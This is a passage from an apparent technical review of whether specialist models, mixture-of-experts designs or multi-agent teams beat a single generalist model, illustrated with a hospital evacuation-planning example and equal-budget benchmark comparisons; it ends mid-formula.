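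An owner can also withdraw their expert from the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model got worse at writing news and hardly changed on other tasks. It is less certain that an owner's data stay private. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 documents used to train the mathematics expert and recovered 0.7% of them almost word for word, compared with 0.1% from a model that was not trained on them. Even a 0.7% recovery rate would be a serious leak for patient records, and they recommend training with formal privacy protection if the data are sensitive.

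In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the method to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and use tools. They trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety (refusing harmful requests) and joined them to a frozen expert from the original model. The combined model averaged 49.1 across seven test categories, compared with 50.5 for a single model retrained on everything. Swapping in a better code expert raised the code score from 33.4 to 49.9 and changed no other category by more than two points. A hospital would want to be able to update one expert in this way, with little effect on the rest of the model, when its fleet changes.

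However, the parts are less independent than this suggests. Morrison and colleagues had to average the shared layers, which had drifted apart during training, and then train a new router. The chat score fell from 48.9 in the original model to 38.7. The joined model also needed at least four of its five experts active for each token. With three, its overall score dropped to 36.8.

### Comparison with an assembled team

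| | Standard mixture-of-experts | Separately trained experts, joined | Assembled team |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is selected | Sub-networks within a layer | Sub-networks, each trained on one owner's data or for one skill | Whole models or agents |
| When | For every token, in every layer | For every token, in every layer | For each task or subtask |
| By whom | A router trained with the experts | A router assembled from separately trained rows, or trained after joining | A coordinator or a developer |
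| Were the parts trained together? | Yes | No, but each was trained alongside the same base model | Usually not |
| Can a part be inspected? | Only with research tools, and its role is usually mixed | Its training data are known, but its output is still a list of numbers | Yes, through its reports and tool calls |
| Can a part be replaced? | Not as a self-contained specialist | Yes, though the router may need retraining | Yes, if the substitute accepts the same input |
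| Can a part be tested alone? | Not meaningfully | Yes, together with the base model | Yes |
| How do parts communicate? | The layer adds their outputs, and all tokens share the attention steps | In the same way | By messages, files or other handoffs |

A frontier generalist may itself be a mixture-of-experts model. Herbst and colleagues call this the dominant design for scaling up language models, and DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion weights, is one example. Outsiders can't always tell whether a closed model uses this design, because companies often don't publish the details. The specialists in an assembled team can be mixture-of-experts models too. The same network could therefore be the generalist or a member of the team, so it is misleading to describe the contrast between a mixture-of-experts model and a team as "specialists against generalist".

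For planning, the important difference between a mixture-of-experts model and a team of specialist models is how information moves. If a mixture-of-experts model has both the patient list and the fleet records in its prompt, different experts may process the tokens for "ventilator" and "ambulance", but attention in every layer can still connect the two facts. A team of separate models can connect them only through its specialists' reports.

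## How much can specialist models add to the best generalist?

A library can raise a planner's success rate only on tasks that its best generalist fails and some other member solves. Researchers call this complementarity. If the best generalist solves G tasks out of N, and at least one member of the library solves U of them, the most that the library can add is

(U − G) / N.

A specialist's average score doesn't show how much it would add to a generalist. Suppose a hospital's generalist makes valid plans for 80 of 100 practice evacuations. A specialist that succeeds in 75 adds nothing if the generalist also succeeds in all 75. Another that succeeds in only 10 could raise the total to 90, if the generalist fails all ten and the coordinator picks the right model for each evacuation.

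### The ceiling for a library of generalists

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the numbers needed to work out this ceiling for current models. It presents the Embodied Agent Arena, a benchmark of 1,000 cases, of which 157 are simulated planning tasks involving household chores, navigation and simple science experiments. Ten general-purpose models each worked alone on the same tasks. A model succeeded if every goal condition held at the end. None of the tasks was safety-critical.

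| Models | Planning tasks solved | Share of 157 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 126 | 80.3% |
| Astra or Gemini 4 Argon | 137 | 87.3% |
| At least one of the ten | 142 | 90.4% |

The other nine models could therefore add at most 16 tasks to Astra's total, or about 10 percentage points. Gemini 4 Argon accounts for 11 of the 16, and the other eight models together add only five more. A weaker generalist could gain much more. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 100 tasks, so a hospital that relied on it could gain up to 42 from the same library.

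These gains assume a perfect selector, which always picks a model that will succeed if there is one. Huang and colleagues call the 142 "retrospective coverage" because they counted it after the results were known. A real coordinator has to choose beforehand, and a wrong choice can lose a task the generalist would have solved.

The published scores show how good the choice between Astra and Gemini would have to be. Gemini solved 110 tasks, so both models solved 99, only Astra solved 27, only Gemini solved 11, and both failed 20. The choice matters on 27 + 11 = 38 tasks. If the coordinator picks the right model on a fraction q of those, the pair solves

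99 + 38q

tasks. This beats Astra's 126 only if q is above 27/38, or about 71%. At 80% accuracy the pair solves about 129 tasks, three more than Astra alone, and a coin toss would bring it down to 118.

Even the 16 extra tasks may be partly due to luck, because each model attempted each planning task only once. If Astra had a 50% chance of solving some of the tasks it failed, giving it a second attempt might have helped as much as adding a different model. It would be fairer to compare ten attempts by Astra with one attempt by each of ten models.

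However, the ceiling may understate what a library of real specialists could add, because all ten models are generalists that differ mainly in size and in which company trained them. All ten failed the same fifteen tasks, eight of which required a simulated person to sit on a piece of furniture. In one sofa task, Gemini 4 Argon and a DeepSeek model both gave the command to sit, reported being seated and stopped, but the checking program found that neither had succeeded. These are correlated errors, meaning mistakes that several models make on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Adding another similar generalist would probably not help much, but a model trained specifically on body positions might, which is the best argument for specialists in these results.

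A coordinator can choose between models more easily when the kinds of work are clearly different, such as writing a plan and moving a robot's gripper. Claude Opus 5.5 solved only 48.4% of the planning tasks, but it had the highest score on 182 robot-handling tasks, with 47.8% against Astra's 41.8%. However, this ranking depends on the mix of tasks. The handling tasks come from 13 sources, and if each source counts equally, Gemini 4 Argon overtakes Opus by 47.4% to 44.5%.

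### What specialised training adds

Trained specialists can make a much larger difference in robot control. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a study from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Anyverse Dynamics, tested robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and an instruction into movements. It compared one shared policy, trained on all 100 household tasks in a simulator, with a bank of policies of the same design, each trained on a subset of the tasks. The shared policy succeeded in 272 of 1,000 runs and the bank in 406. The bank completed 80 of the tasks at least once, compared with 70 for the shared policy.

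The bank needed no coordinator because the developers had used earlier evaluations to decide which policy would handle each task, and had fixed the list before the test. A hospital could do the same for routine jobs it knows in advance, but an unusual evacuation would not be on the list.

The study attributes the gain to specialisation, checkpoint selection and execution settings together. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one point in its training. If developers compare several checkpoints on each task and keep the best, the score can rise even if no policy has learned a speciality. Execution settings include how many movements the robot makes before it looks again, and the developers also chose these separately for each task. The study didn't test a larger shared policy with the same total computation as the specialists, which might have closed some of the gap.

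Caution is also warranted because the 40.60% comes from public tasks that the developers ran themselves. On the organisers' hidden set, their action model without a coordinator succeeded in 30.95% of runs. That rate is closer to the shared policy's public score than to the bank's, although the submitted system may have used a different configuration.

None of these robot tests measured whether a plan obeyed safety constraints. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGen-LLM*, trained specialists for exactly this. They started with small open models and used PDDL3, a version of the planning language PDDL in which a problem can include rules that every valid plan must obey. There were four kinds of problem:

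- In Blocksworld, a robot rearranges stacked blocks and must place the supporting ones first.
- In Ferry, a boat carries cars and must call at certain places before delivering them.
- In Grippers, a robot delivers objects to a room, sometimes without using one of its two grippers.
- In Spanner, a worker tightens nuts in a safe order and may enter the tool shed only once.

The training had two stages. First, the models learned from correct plans that a conventional planning program had written and a validator had checked. Second, the models wrote eight plans of their own for each problem, and the validator scored them. A valid plan scored +1, and an unreadable one scored −1. A plan that broke a safety rule scored between −0.9 and −0.6, depending on how far it got before breaking the rule. A plan that ran safely but missed part of the goal scored between −0.4 and −0.1.

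Suppose a correct plan has ten steps and the model's plan breaks a safety rule at step 4. Its score is −0.9 + 0.3 × 4/10 = −0.78. A safe plan that meets two of three goals scores −0.4 + 0.3 × 2/3 = −0.2. The training compares each score with the average of the eight scores, so it favours the safe but incomplete plan over the unsafe one.

Fan and colleagues tested 50 new problems of each kind. The results for their best model, based on Qwen3-14B, were:

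| Problem | Success after stage 1 | Success after both | Safety violations after stage 1 | Safety violations after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 70% | 88% | 2% | 0% |
| Ferry | 86% | 96% | 10% | 0% |
| Grippers | 92% | 98% | 4% | 2% |
| Spanner | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Across all 200 problems, violations fell from eight plans to one, so the second stage improved safety more than the average success rate suggests. However, zero violations in 50 plans is compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. The validator also stops at a plan's first failure, so it may miss a safety violation that comes after another kind of failure. This is how the untrained Qwen model could fail every Ferry problem with no recorded safety violations.

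The trained model also did worse when Fan and colleagues gave it the same problems in ordinary English. Its success rate fell from 95.5% to 84%, and safety violations rose from one plan in 200 to eight in 200. A coordinator that sends requests to such a specialist in ordinary language could lose much of the benefit of the training.

Fan and colleagues also claim that their models beat frontier commercial ones, but their evidence is weak. The only commercial model in that comparison was GPT-5 Nano, a small version of GPT-5, which had no training on these problems. It solved 18% of the Blocksworld problems and 20% of the Ferry ones. On Grippers it solved 94%, less than the Qwen specialist (98%) but more than a second specialist based on Llama-8B (82%).

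Fan and colleagues tested the larger GPT-5.2 separately against conventional planning programs, on harder problems that they say were beyond their own trained models. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld and all 48 Grippers problems. They report no safety-violation rate for either GPT-5 model, so the study can't show that the specialist is safer than the best generalist.

The specialists' range is also narrow. The Blocksworld tests had three to six blocks, and all four kinds of problem appeared in training. A hospital would need to write its own constraints and produce hundreds of solved examples before it could train an evacuation specialist this way.

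### Turning specialists into one model

Specialists can also teach a generalist. In *SEAgent*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to operate five desktop programs, including a code editor, an image editor and a word processor. The tasks weren't safety-critical. Each specialist explored one program. One model set it increasingly hard tasks, and another judged which of its steps were right, so the specialist could learn from its own attempts without human examples.

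Sun and colleagues then trained a fresh copy of the original model to imitate about 3,500 successful runs from the five specialists. This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of others. Finally, the combined model practised on all five programs.

| Model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Original model | 11.3% |
| One model trained directly on all five programs | 30.6% |
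| Five specialists, each on its own program | 32.2% |
| One model distilled from the specialists and trained further | 34.5% |

The distilled model beat the matching specialist on every program, by 0.7 to 3.8 points. Imitation alone was apparently not enough, since the model that had only learned from examples scored 27.9%. The final practice therefore made a large difference, but the specialists didn't get the same extra training, which makes the comparison less fair. However, Sun and colleagues report that the specialists' progress had levelled off after three rounds, so more practice on a single program might not have helped them much.

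In both the robot study and SEAgent, a single model that learned everything at once did worse than a set of specialists. The robot study suggests distilling its policies into one model but did not test this, so SEAgent's distillation result may not carry over to physical control.

If distillation did work for evacuation planning, one model could learn from both a clinical and a fleet specialist and might avoid the ventilator mistake. But the hospital could no longer replace the fleet specialist separately. The combined model would still need the current fleet records, because training can't supply facts that change every hour.

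### How long a specialist's lead lasts

A specialist model can lose its advantage when a better generalist comes out. When Sun and colleagues published their results in August 2025, their specialists were well ahead of every general model in the comparison, the best of which, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 21.7%. Newer versions have since replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a hospital that chose a specialist based on this comparison would need to repeat it.

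Specialists may have already lost their lead in formal-language planning by the time it was published. Fan and colleagues reported in February 2026 that their specialists beat GPT-5 Nano, but in the same paper GPT-5.2 solved problems too hard for those specialists. GPT-6.1 Sol's violation rate on the Bangla planning benchmark was 0.3%, close to the specialist's 0.5%. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the results give little reason to expect a small specialist to beat current generalists when the prompt contains every constraint. The astronomy specialist had already fallen behind a much better general model in the same way, though agents kept using it.

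Evidence from robot control is mixed. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* cites RoboDojo, an evaluation of 42 robot tasks in which GPT-6 Astra ranked above all 40 public policies without any training for those tasks. It still had difficulty with precise and fast movements. RoboDojo is designed for policies that handle a broad range of tasks, so this result may be weak evidence about a policy trained for one narrow job.

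Specialist models still have a large lead on RoboTwin 2.0, a set of 50 simulated two-handed tasks. The robot policy design from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* succeeded in about 94% of runs. In tests by Huang and colleagues, Opus 5.5 completed 23 of the 50 tasks and Gemini 4 Argon completed 14. The conditions differed, and the general models had only one attempt at each task, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. Timing and grip are hard to learn from text and images, which may be why specialised practice still helps here.

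For a hospital, this favours specialists in physical work, such as operating a transport robot, over specialists in writing plans from complete instructions. A lead based on private information, like the fleet specialist's, lasts until a generalist gets the same access. The library entry should therefore record whether a specialist's lead comes from its training or from its access to information. The hospital should also rerun the comparison on the same practice evacuations whenever it changes its generalist.

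## Does a team outperform a single agent on the same budget?

A team of models usually does more computation than a single model, and extra computation often improves results however it is organised. To find out whether teamwork itself helps, researchers need an equal-budget comparison, in which both sides can use the same amount of computation. So far, single agents have done better on tasks where each step depends on the one before. Teams have gained the most on research tasks that can be split into separate searches, but some of those gains may come from a larger budget.

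### Why the budget matters

A fair test of a team has to let the single generalist spend the same budget on repeated attempts. Suppose a generalist makes a valid evacuation plan in 60% of attempts, while a team of three specialists succeeds 85% of the time but costs three times as much. For the same money, the generalist could make three attempts. If the attempts are independent and a verifier can recognise a valid plan, the chance that at least one is valid is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. The real gain would be smaller, because repeated attempts by one model tend to fail on the same cases.

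A well-known claim for teams has this problem. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that splits a research question into parts and sends them to subagents, which search the web at the same time. The lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the weaker Claude Sonnet 4, both general models rather than trained specialists. On Anthropic's internal research test, the team scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One question asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answer by dividing the companies among its subagents, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

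The team also used far more computation. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. If the tasks were similar, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure facts online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concluded that teams work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem. The 90.2% figure therefore can't show how the single agent would have performed with as many tokens as the team.

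The comparison also depends on whether the budget is measured in tokens, money or time. If a small specialist costs a tenth as much per token as a generalist, a team of them could write ten times as many tokens for the same money. An equal-token test would not measure this advantage. In an emergency, time may be the scarcest resource, and a team can save it by working in parallel, even when it uses more tokens.

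### Gains in finance and losses in planning

Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tried to separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of budget. They tested 260 configurations, each of which combined a model, a design and a benchmark. The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and date from 2025 or earlier. There was one single-agent design and four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, three agents work alone, and their answers are joined together without any comparison.
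- In a centralised team, a coordinator directs three agents over up to five rounds.
- In a decentralised team, three agents debate with each other for three rounds.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents exchange some messages directly.

The agents in a team were copies of one model with different instructions, which makes them role-only specialists. The study therefore varied how agents communicated but not their skills. None of the six benchmarks was safety-critical, and the results don't include a rate of hard-constraint violations.

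| Benchmark | Single agent's success | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
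| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so +80.8% means success in financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. On PlanCraft, the independent teams succeeded in only 17% of tasks. Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but that figure averages out the difference between finance and planning.

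Kim and colleagues examined records of the agents' work to find the cause of the difference. In PlanCraft, an agent must craft an object in the video game Minecraft from a given inventory. One task was to make a diorite wall. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of diorite into the crafting grid and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. Only the third agent's work was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could already see the inventory. The team spent much of its effort on messages about the task.

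The financial questions were much easier to divide. One agent could read regulatory news, another could search company filings and a third could assess the effect on operations. They could work at the same time, and the coordinator combined their findings at the end. A single agent had to do the same searches in sequence and covered less material. Anthropic had similarly warned in 2025 that teams were a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other.

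An evacuation plan involves both kinds of work. Finding free beds, usable vehicles and open roads takes three separate searches. Assigning 12 patients to four ambulances is more like PlanCraft, because every assignment uses up capacity that another patient might need. If these results carry over from finance and Minecraft, a hospital might do best with several agents to collect the facts and one to write the schedule.

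### How equal were the budgets?

All the designs had the same tools and task instructions, but it is hard to tell how closely Kim and colleagues matched the computation. They say they matched both the total number of reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt, and the maximum number of iterations. However, the settings in their appendix allow a single agent 10 iterations, a decentralised team 3 agents × 3 rounds × 3 iterations = 27, and the agents in a centralised team up to 3 × 5 × 3 = 45.

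The teams also took many more turns per task: a single agent averaged 7.2, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. The paper reports that the teams' token budgets were 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's, but those multiples match the ratios of turns almost exactly, so they may not measure tokens. However, its figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that a centralised team used about three times as many tokens as a single agent.

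If the teams did have a larger computation budget, part of the 80.8% gain in finance may come from that. The PlanCraft result would then be even stronger evidence against teams, because they did much worse despite the extra computation.

### Is there a threshold at 45%?

Kim and colleagues also propose choosing between the designs based on how often a single agent succeeds. Once it succeeds more than about 45% of the time, adding agents tends to make results worse. One reason is that a strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

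The rule comes from a regression, a formula fitted to the 260 results that predicts success from 19 factors. In this formula, adding agents changes the predicted success in proportion to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236, or about 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of roughly 45%. Above that point, more agents lower the prediction.

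The threshold is much less precise than it sounds. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Even with the second number held fixed, the threshold could lie between 0.31 standard deviations below the average and 0.66 above it. The 260 configurations also come from only six benchmarks, so they aren't independent. When Kim and colleagues corrected for this, the p-value of the interaction behind the threshold rose from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer significant by the usual standard.

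They still call the saturation effect their most robust finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's success rate remains significant after the same correction. But that coefficient is positive, so it shows that all the designs tend to score higher on tasks where a single agent does well, which is a different and less surprising claim.

Some individual results also break the rule. OpenAI's models averaged 46.5% alone on the financial questions, just above the threshold, and 79% in centralised teams. On Workbench, single agents succeeded 62.9% of the time, yet decentralised teams did slightly better. The rule was right in 15 of 16 cases on the two software benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. However, each success rate there comes from only 20 tasks and typically has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

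The 45% figure is best used as a rough warning that a team adds little when one agent already does well. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 98.7% on the Bangla planning problems, which is so far above 45% that the exact threshold doesn't matter.

### Do teams multiply errors?

Kim and colleagues report an error amplification factor of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralised ones, where a single agent counts as 1. This factor estimates how much extra work the agents' coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in their records. It does not mean that an independent team fails 17 times as often as a single agent.

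Kim and colleagues also define a simpler measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, which is only about 1.1 to 1.3. Across all the benchmarks, single agents failed 53.4% of the time and independent teams 63.0%, a ratio of 1.18. This ratio is far more relevant to a hospital than the first measure, although neither reflects how serious the failures are.

Error amplification did not significantly predict success, either alone (p = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (p = 0.332). However, higher amplification was associated with lower scores on tasks where single agents did well (p = 0.022), and this result held after correcting for having only six benchmarks. The regression was poorly suited to the question because each design had a single amplification figure for all benchmarks. With only five values, it is hard to separate amplification from other differences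 between the designs.

A coordinator may still catch some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out a previously established fact in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% when a coordinator combined their work. In the hospital example, by contrast, the coordinator never received the fact that mattered.

### How well do the results predict new cases?

The full formula explains about 37% of the variation among results not used to fit it (cross-validated R² of 0.373). A much simpler formula, based only on the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reaches 0.360. Adding the detailed measurements of coordination therefore improved the prediction very little.

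The formula was better at ranking designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing. Those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that predicting success rates on a new kind of task is much harder. They also tried the formula on three newer models, using the web research benchmark. It predicted each time that the hybrid team would win, and each time it was wrong:

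| Model | Single agent | Best team | Hybrid team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 48% | 39% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 50% | 44% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 48% | 40% |

Both Gemini models gained a great deal from a good team design, so teams don't necessarily stop being useful as models improve. GPT-5.2 had the same score as the Gemini models on an index of general ability, but it had much less to gain from a team because it was better at working alone.

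### Teams of different models

Kim and colleagues tested 13 teams of mixed models on the web research benchmark to see whether more varied teams do better. In seven teams, a coordinator and its agents ran on different models. These teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower, on average, than teams that used only the stronger model. The other six were debating teams, and they scored 2 points higher than debating teams that used only the stronger model. Kim and colleagues attribute this gain largely to the stronger member.

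In all three model families, a team with a weak coordinator and strong agents beat one with a strong coordinator and weak agents by 2 to 5 points. This suggests that a hospital should spend its money on the specialists before the coordinator, but the evidence is thin. For the Claude models, the paper gives two different scores (43% and 32%) for what appears to be the same all-strong team.

Combining models with different training doesn't help if they work badly together. The worst of the 13 teams used two strong models from different companies, with Gemini 2.5 Pro coordinating GPT-5 agents, and scored 17%, 20 points below the comparison team.

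None of these agents was a specialist trained for one part of the work. Most of the mixed teams combined a better and a worse version of the same general model, so we can infer little from their results about combining a clinical expert with a fleet expert. The Conductor, the trained coordinator described earlier, used general models with more distinct strengths, but its lead shrank when all the models could reason at greater length. A fair test of specialists would need team members that are each better than the generalist at their own part of the work, and the same budget for the team and the generalist.

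### An equal cap on thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), at Stanford University, set a stricter limit on computation in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. They gave single agents and teams the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning before it answers. The single agent could use all of them, while a team had to divide them among its members.

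Each question required several linked facts, such as a film's director, then her birthplace, then the mayor of that town. The agents had no tools and didn't have to make plans. Every team consisted of copies of one model, so the agents were again role-only specialists. Tran and Kiela tested four models (Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-weight DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and five team designs. In the sequential design, a planner splits the question into steps, one agent handles each step and another writes the answer. The other four designs were debate, parallel subtasks, parallel roles such as "sceptic" and "fact extractor", and an ensemble that picks one of several independent answers.

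| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential team | Best team design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% (debate) |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% (debate) |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% (debate) |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% (debate) |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 38.6% | 42.0% (debate) |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% (parallel roles) |

On average, the teams led only at a cap of 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The single agent led from 500 tokens upwards, but at the two largest caps it beat the best team by less than one point.

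Tran and Kiela gave the single agents and the teams the same token limit but did not equalize how many tokens they used. With a limit of 10,000, for instance, a single Qwen agent used an average of about 1,300 tokens on one set of questions, while the debating team used about 4,100 and the ensemble about 5,600. The teams often needed several times as much computation to perform as well as a single agent.

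One important exception was debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which beat the ordinary single agent at every cap on the harder set of questions, by 47.0% to 41.9% at 5,000 tokens and by 45.8% to 42.8% at 10,000. The single agent's instructions may explain part of this gap. When Tran and Kiela asked it to list ambiguities and compare interpretations before answering, its score at 5,000 tokens rose to 45.5%, which closed most of the gap. At 10,000 tokens, the same instruction added less than a point. A fair comparison therefore needs a well-instructed single agent as well as an equal budget.

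The two designs make different mistakes. With Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, only the single agent was right on 124 of 1,175 questions, and only the sequential team was right on 72. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities, so it sometimes found an answer that the single agent had missed, but it also drifted from the question more often. In planning, such drift could mean forgetting a constraint, though these tests can't show how often that would happen.

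Using a better model changed the score much more than using a team did. With no cap on thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 39.9% alone and 39.6% as a sequential team, while Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.1% alone and 48.9% as a sequential team.

### When one agent's reasoning breaks down

Tran and Kiela argue from information theory that messages between agents can't contain more information about the answer than the full context they came from. This favours a single agent only if it uses that context well. They therefore predicted that teams would catch up when the single agent's context was damaged, and tested this with Qwen3-30B and a cap of 1,000 tokens.

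A program corrupted the text by deleting words, masking them, replacing them with random ones or inserting irrelevant sentences. When it replaced 30% of the tokens at random, the single agent still led by 24.3% to 21.7%. When it replaced 70%, the sequential team led by 22.5% to 20.0%. The team also led slightly, by 23.1% to 22.0%, when the program masked 70% of the words. The single agent stayed ahead at the heaviest level of deletion and at every level of irrelevant sentences.

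According to the appendix, the program corrupted the model's own reasoning after the model had written it, and left the question intact. The results are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a hospital's fleet records are missing or too long to read. A team may have performed better because each agent turned its damaged reasoning into a short, clean message for the next, but Tran and Kiela didn't test that explanation directly.

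### One agent with several skills

If role-only specialists differ only in their instructions, a developer can give all the instructions to one agent instead. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, calls each set of instructions a skill, which has a short description, a procedure and sometimes a tool. The agent picks the skills it needs and does all the work in one context, so it doesn't have to pass reports to other agents.

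Li converted three small teams of GPT-4o-mini agents into single agents. In the mathematics team, one agent split the problem, a second solved it and a third checked the result. The single agent that replaced them did all three steps in one reply.

| Task | Accuracy: team / single agent | Tokens: team / single agent |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 94% / 92% | 1,407 / 616 |
| Programming | 100% / 100% | 1,400 / 749 |
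| Linked factual questions | 84% / 88% | 4,359 / 1,816 |

The single agent was roughly as accurate as the team while using 54% fewer tokens on average and taking about half as long. The budgets were therefore unequal, in the team's favour. The programming score is weak evidence because it only measured whether the code had valid syntax. The tasks were also easy and the model is old, so larger differences might appear in harder work.

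According to Li, the conversion can work only if all the agents use the same model and see the same history, and their work can be put in order without losing information. It fails when agents have private information, different abilities or opposing goals, or when they need to produce independent answers. The fleet specialist in the hospital example has private information, so instructions alone can't replace it.

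A single agent can also have too many skills. Li tested libraries of 5 to 200 skills and found that the agent chose reliably up to a certain size, after which its accuracy fell sharply. Similar skill descriptions were a major cause. The problem shrank when the skills were grouped so that the agent picked a category first and then a skill within it. A hospital with a large library would face a similar problem whether the entries were skills or whole models, because something still has to choose between them.

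### How much time can a team save?

Even a team that is no more accurate may finish sooner. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language model teams as distributed systems*, apply ideas from distributed computing, the study of how many computers can share one job. The basic limit is Amdahl's law. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and n agents share it equally, the greatest possible speed-up is

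1 / ((1 − p) + p / n).

Suppose one agent needs 60 minutes to plan an evacuation and 60% of the work can run in parallel. Then 24 minutes of work must happen in order, and four agents can share the other 36 minutes in 9 minutes each. The team takes 33 minutes, a speed-up of 60/33, or about 1.8. Even an unlimited number of agents would need at least 24 minutes, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5.

Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. If the total work stayed the same, Amdahl's law implies that a 90% cut requires at least 90% of the work to run in parallel. That share is plausible for looking up hundreds of board members, but much less so for planning a schedule in which every vehicle assignment affects the next.

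Amdahl's law also assumes that coordination takes no time. If each agent after the first adds 3 minutes of messages and waiting, the same evacuation plan takes 45 minutes with two agents, 42 with three or four, and just over 43 with five.

Mieczkowski and colleagues found the same kind of shortfall when they tested teams of one to five agents on three coding tasks. Even on the task with the most parallel work, the teams were significantly slower than the theoretical limit. All the agents were copies of one model, and the researchers had fixed in advance which steps depended on which. In a real evacuation, the coordinator would have to work out those dependencies itself.

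The best team size also depends on the model. Kim and colleagues estimate from their results that six agents would need about 69 turns, compared with 7.2 for one, and argue that on a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four leave each agent too little for reasoning. Yet when they tested larger teams, the weak Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer agents in debating teams, and gained little from having more than five in teams with a coordinator.

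## What information is lost when specialists report to a coordinator?

A specialist that reports to a coordinator condenses a large record into a short message, so some information is unavoidably lost. The harm depends on which facts the message leaves out and whether the coordinator can retrieve them.

### The data processing inequality

Suppose each of the hospital's four ambulances is equally likely to carry a ventilator or not. There are 2⁴ = 16 possibilities, so the full fleet record holds log₂ 16 = 4 bits of information about the ventilators. The report "two ambulances have a ventilator" leaves six possibilities, so it supplies log₂(16/6), or about 1.4 bits. The report "four ambulances are available" supplies none, because all 16 possibilities remain.

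Mutual information, written I(Y; C), is the average number of bits that C supplies about Y. The data processing inequality applies when someone makes a message M out of C alone, with no other source of information about Y:

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; C)

A summary can't contain more information about a question than the material it summarises. The same is true of a summary of that summary, so a fact that one report omits can't reappear in later summaries unless somebody returns to the source.

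Tran and Kiela base their argument for single agents on this inequality. C is everything the single agent sees, and M is the set of messages that the team's last agent sees. A planner with C could write those messages itself and make the same decision the team would make from them, so it would make the same errors. It might also do better by using a fact that the messages left out. An ideal planner that sees everything therefore does at least as well as a team that works from reports.

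The proof doesn't cover real models, which use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela represent this by replacing C with a degraded version, which stands for the part of the context the model manages to use. The degraded version can't contain more information than C, but it may well contain less than M. If a fleet specialist with two pages of records notices the ventilators and a generalist with 500 pages overlooks them, the team has the better information in practice.

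*PACE* (2026) points out that the argument also assumes both sides have the same token budget. Teams can avoid the limit when a task needs separate contexts or tools that run in parallel. And a generalist that isn't allowed to open the clinical records never had C.

### Missing information and misused information

Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, a paper they revised in November 2026, split a planner's expected loss into two parts:

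expected loss = V(H) + e(H)

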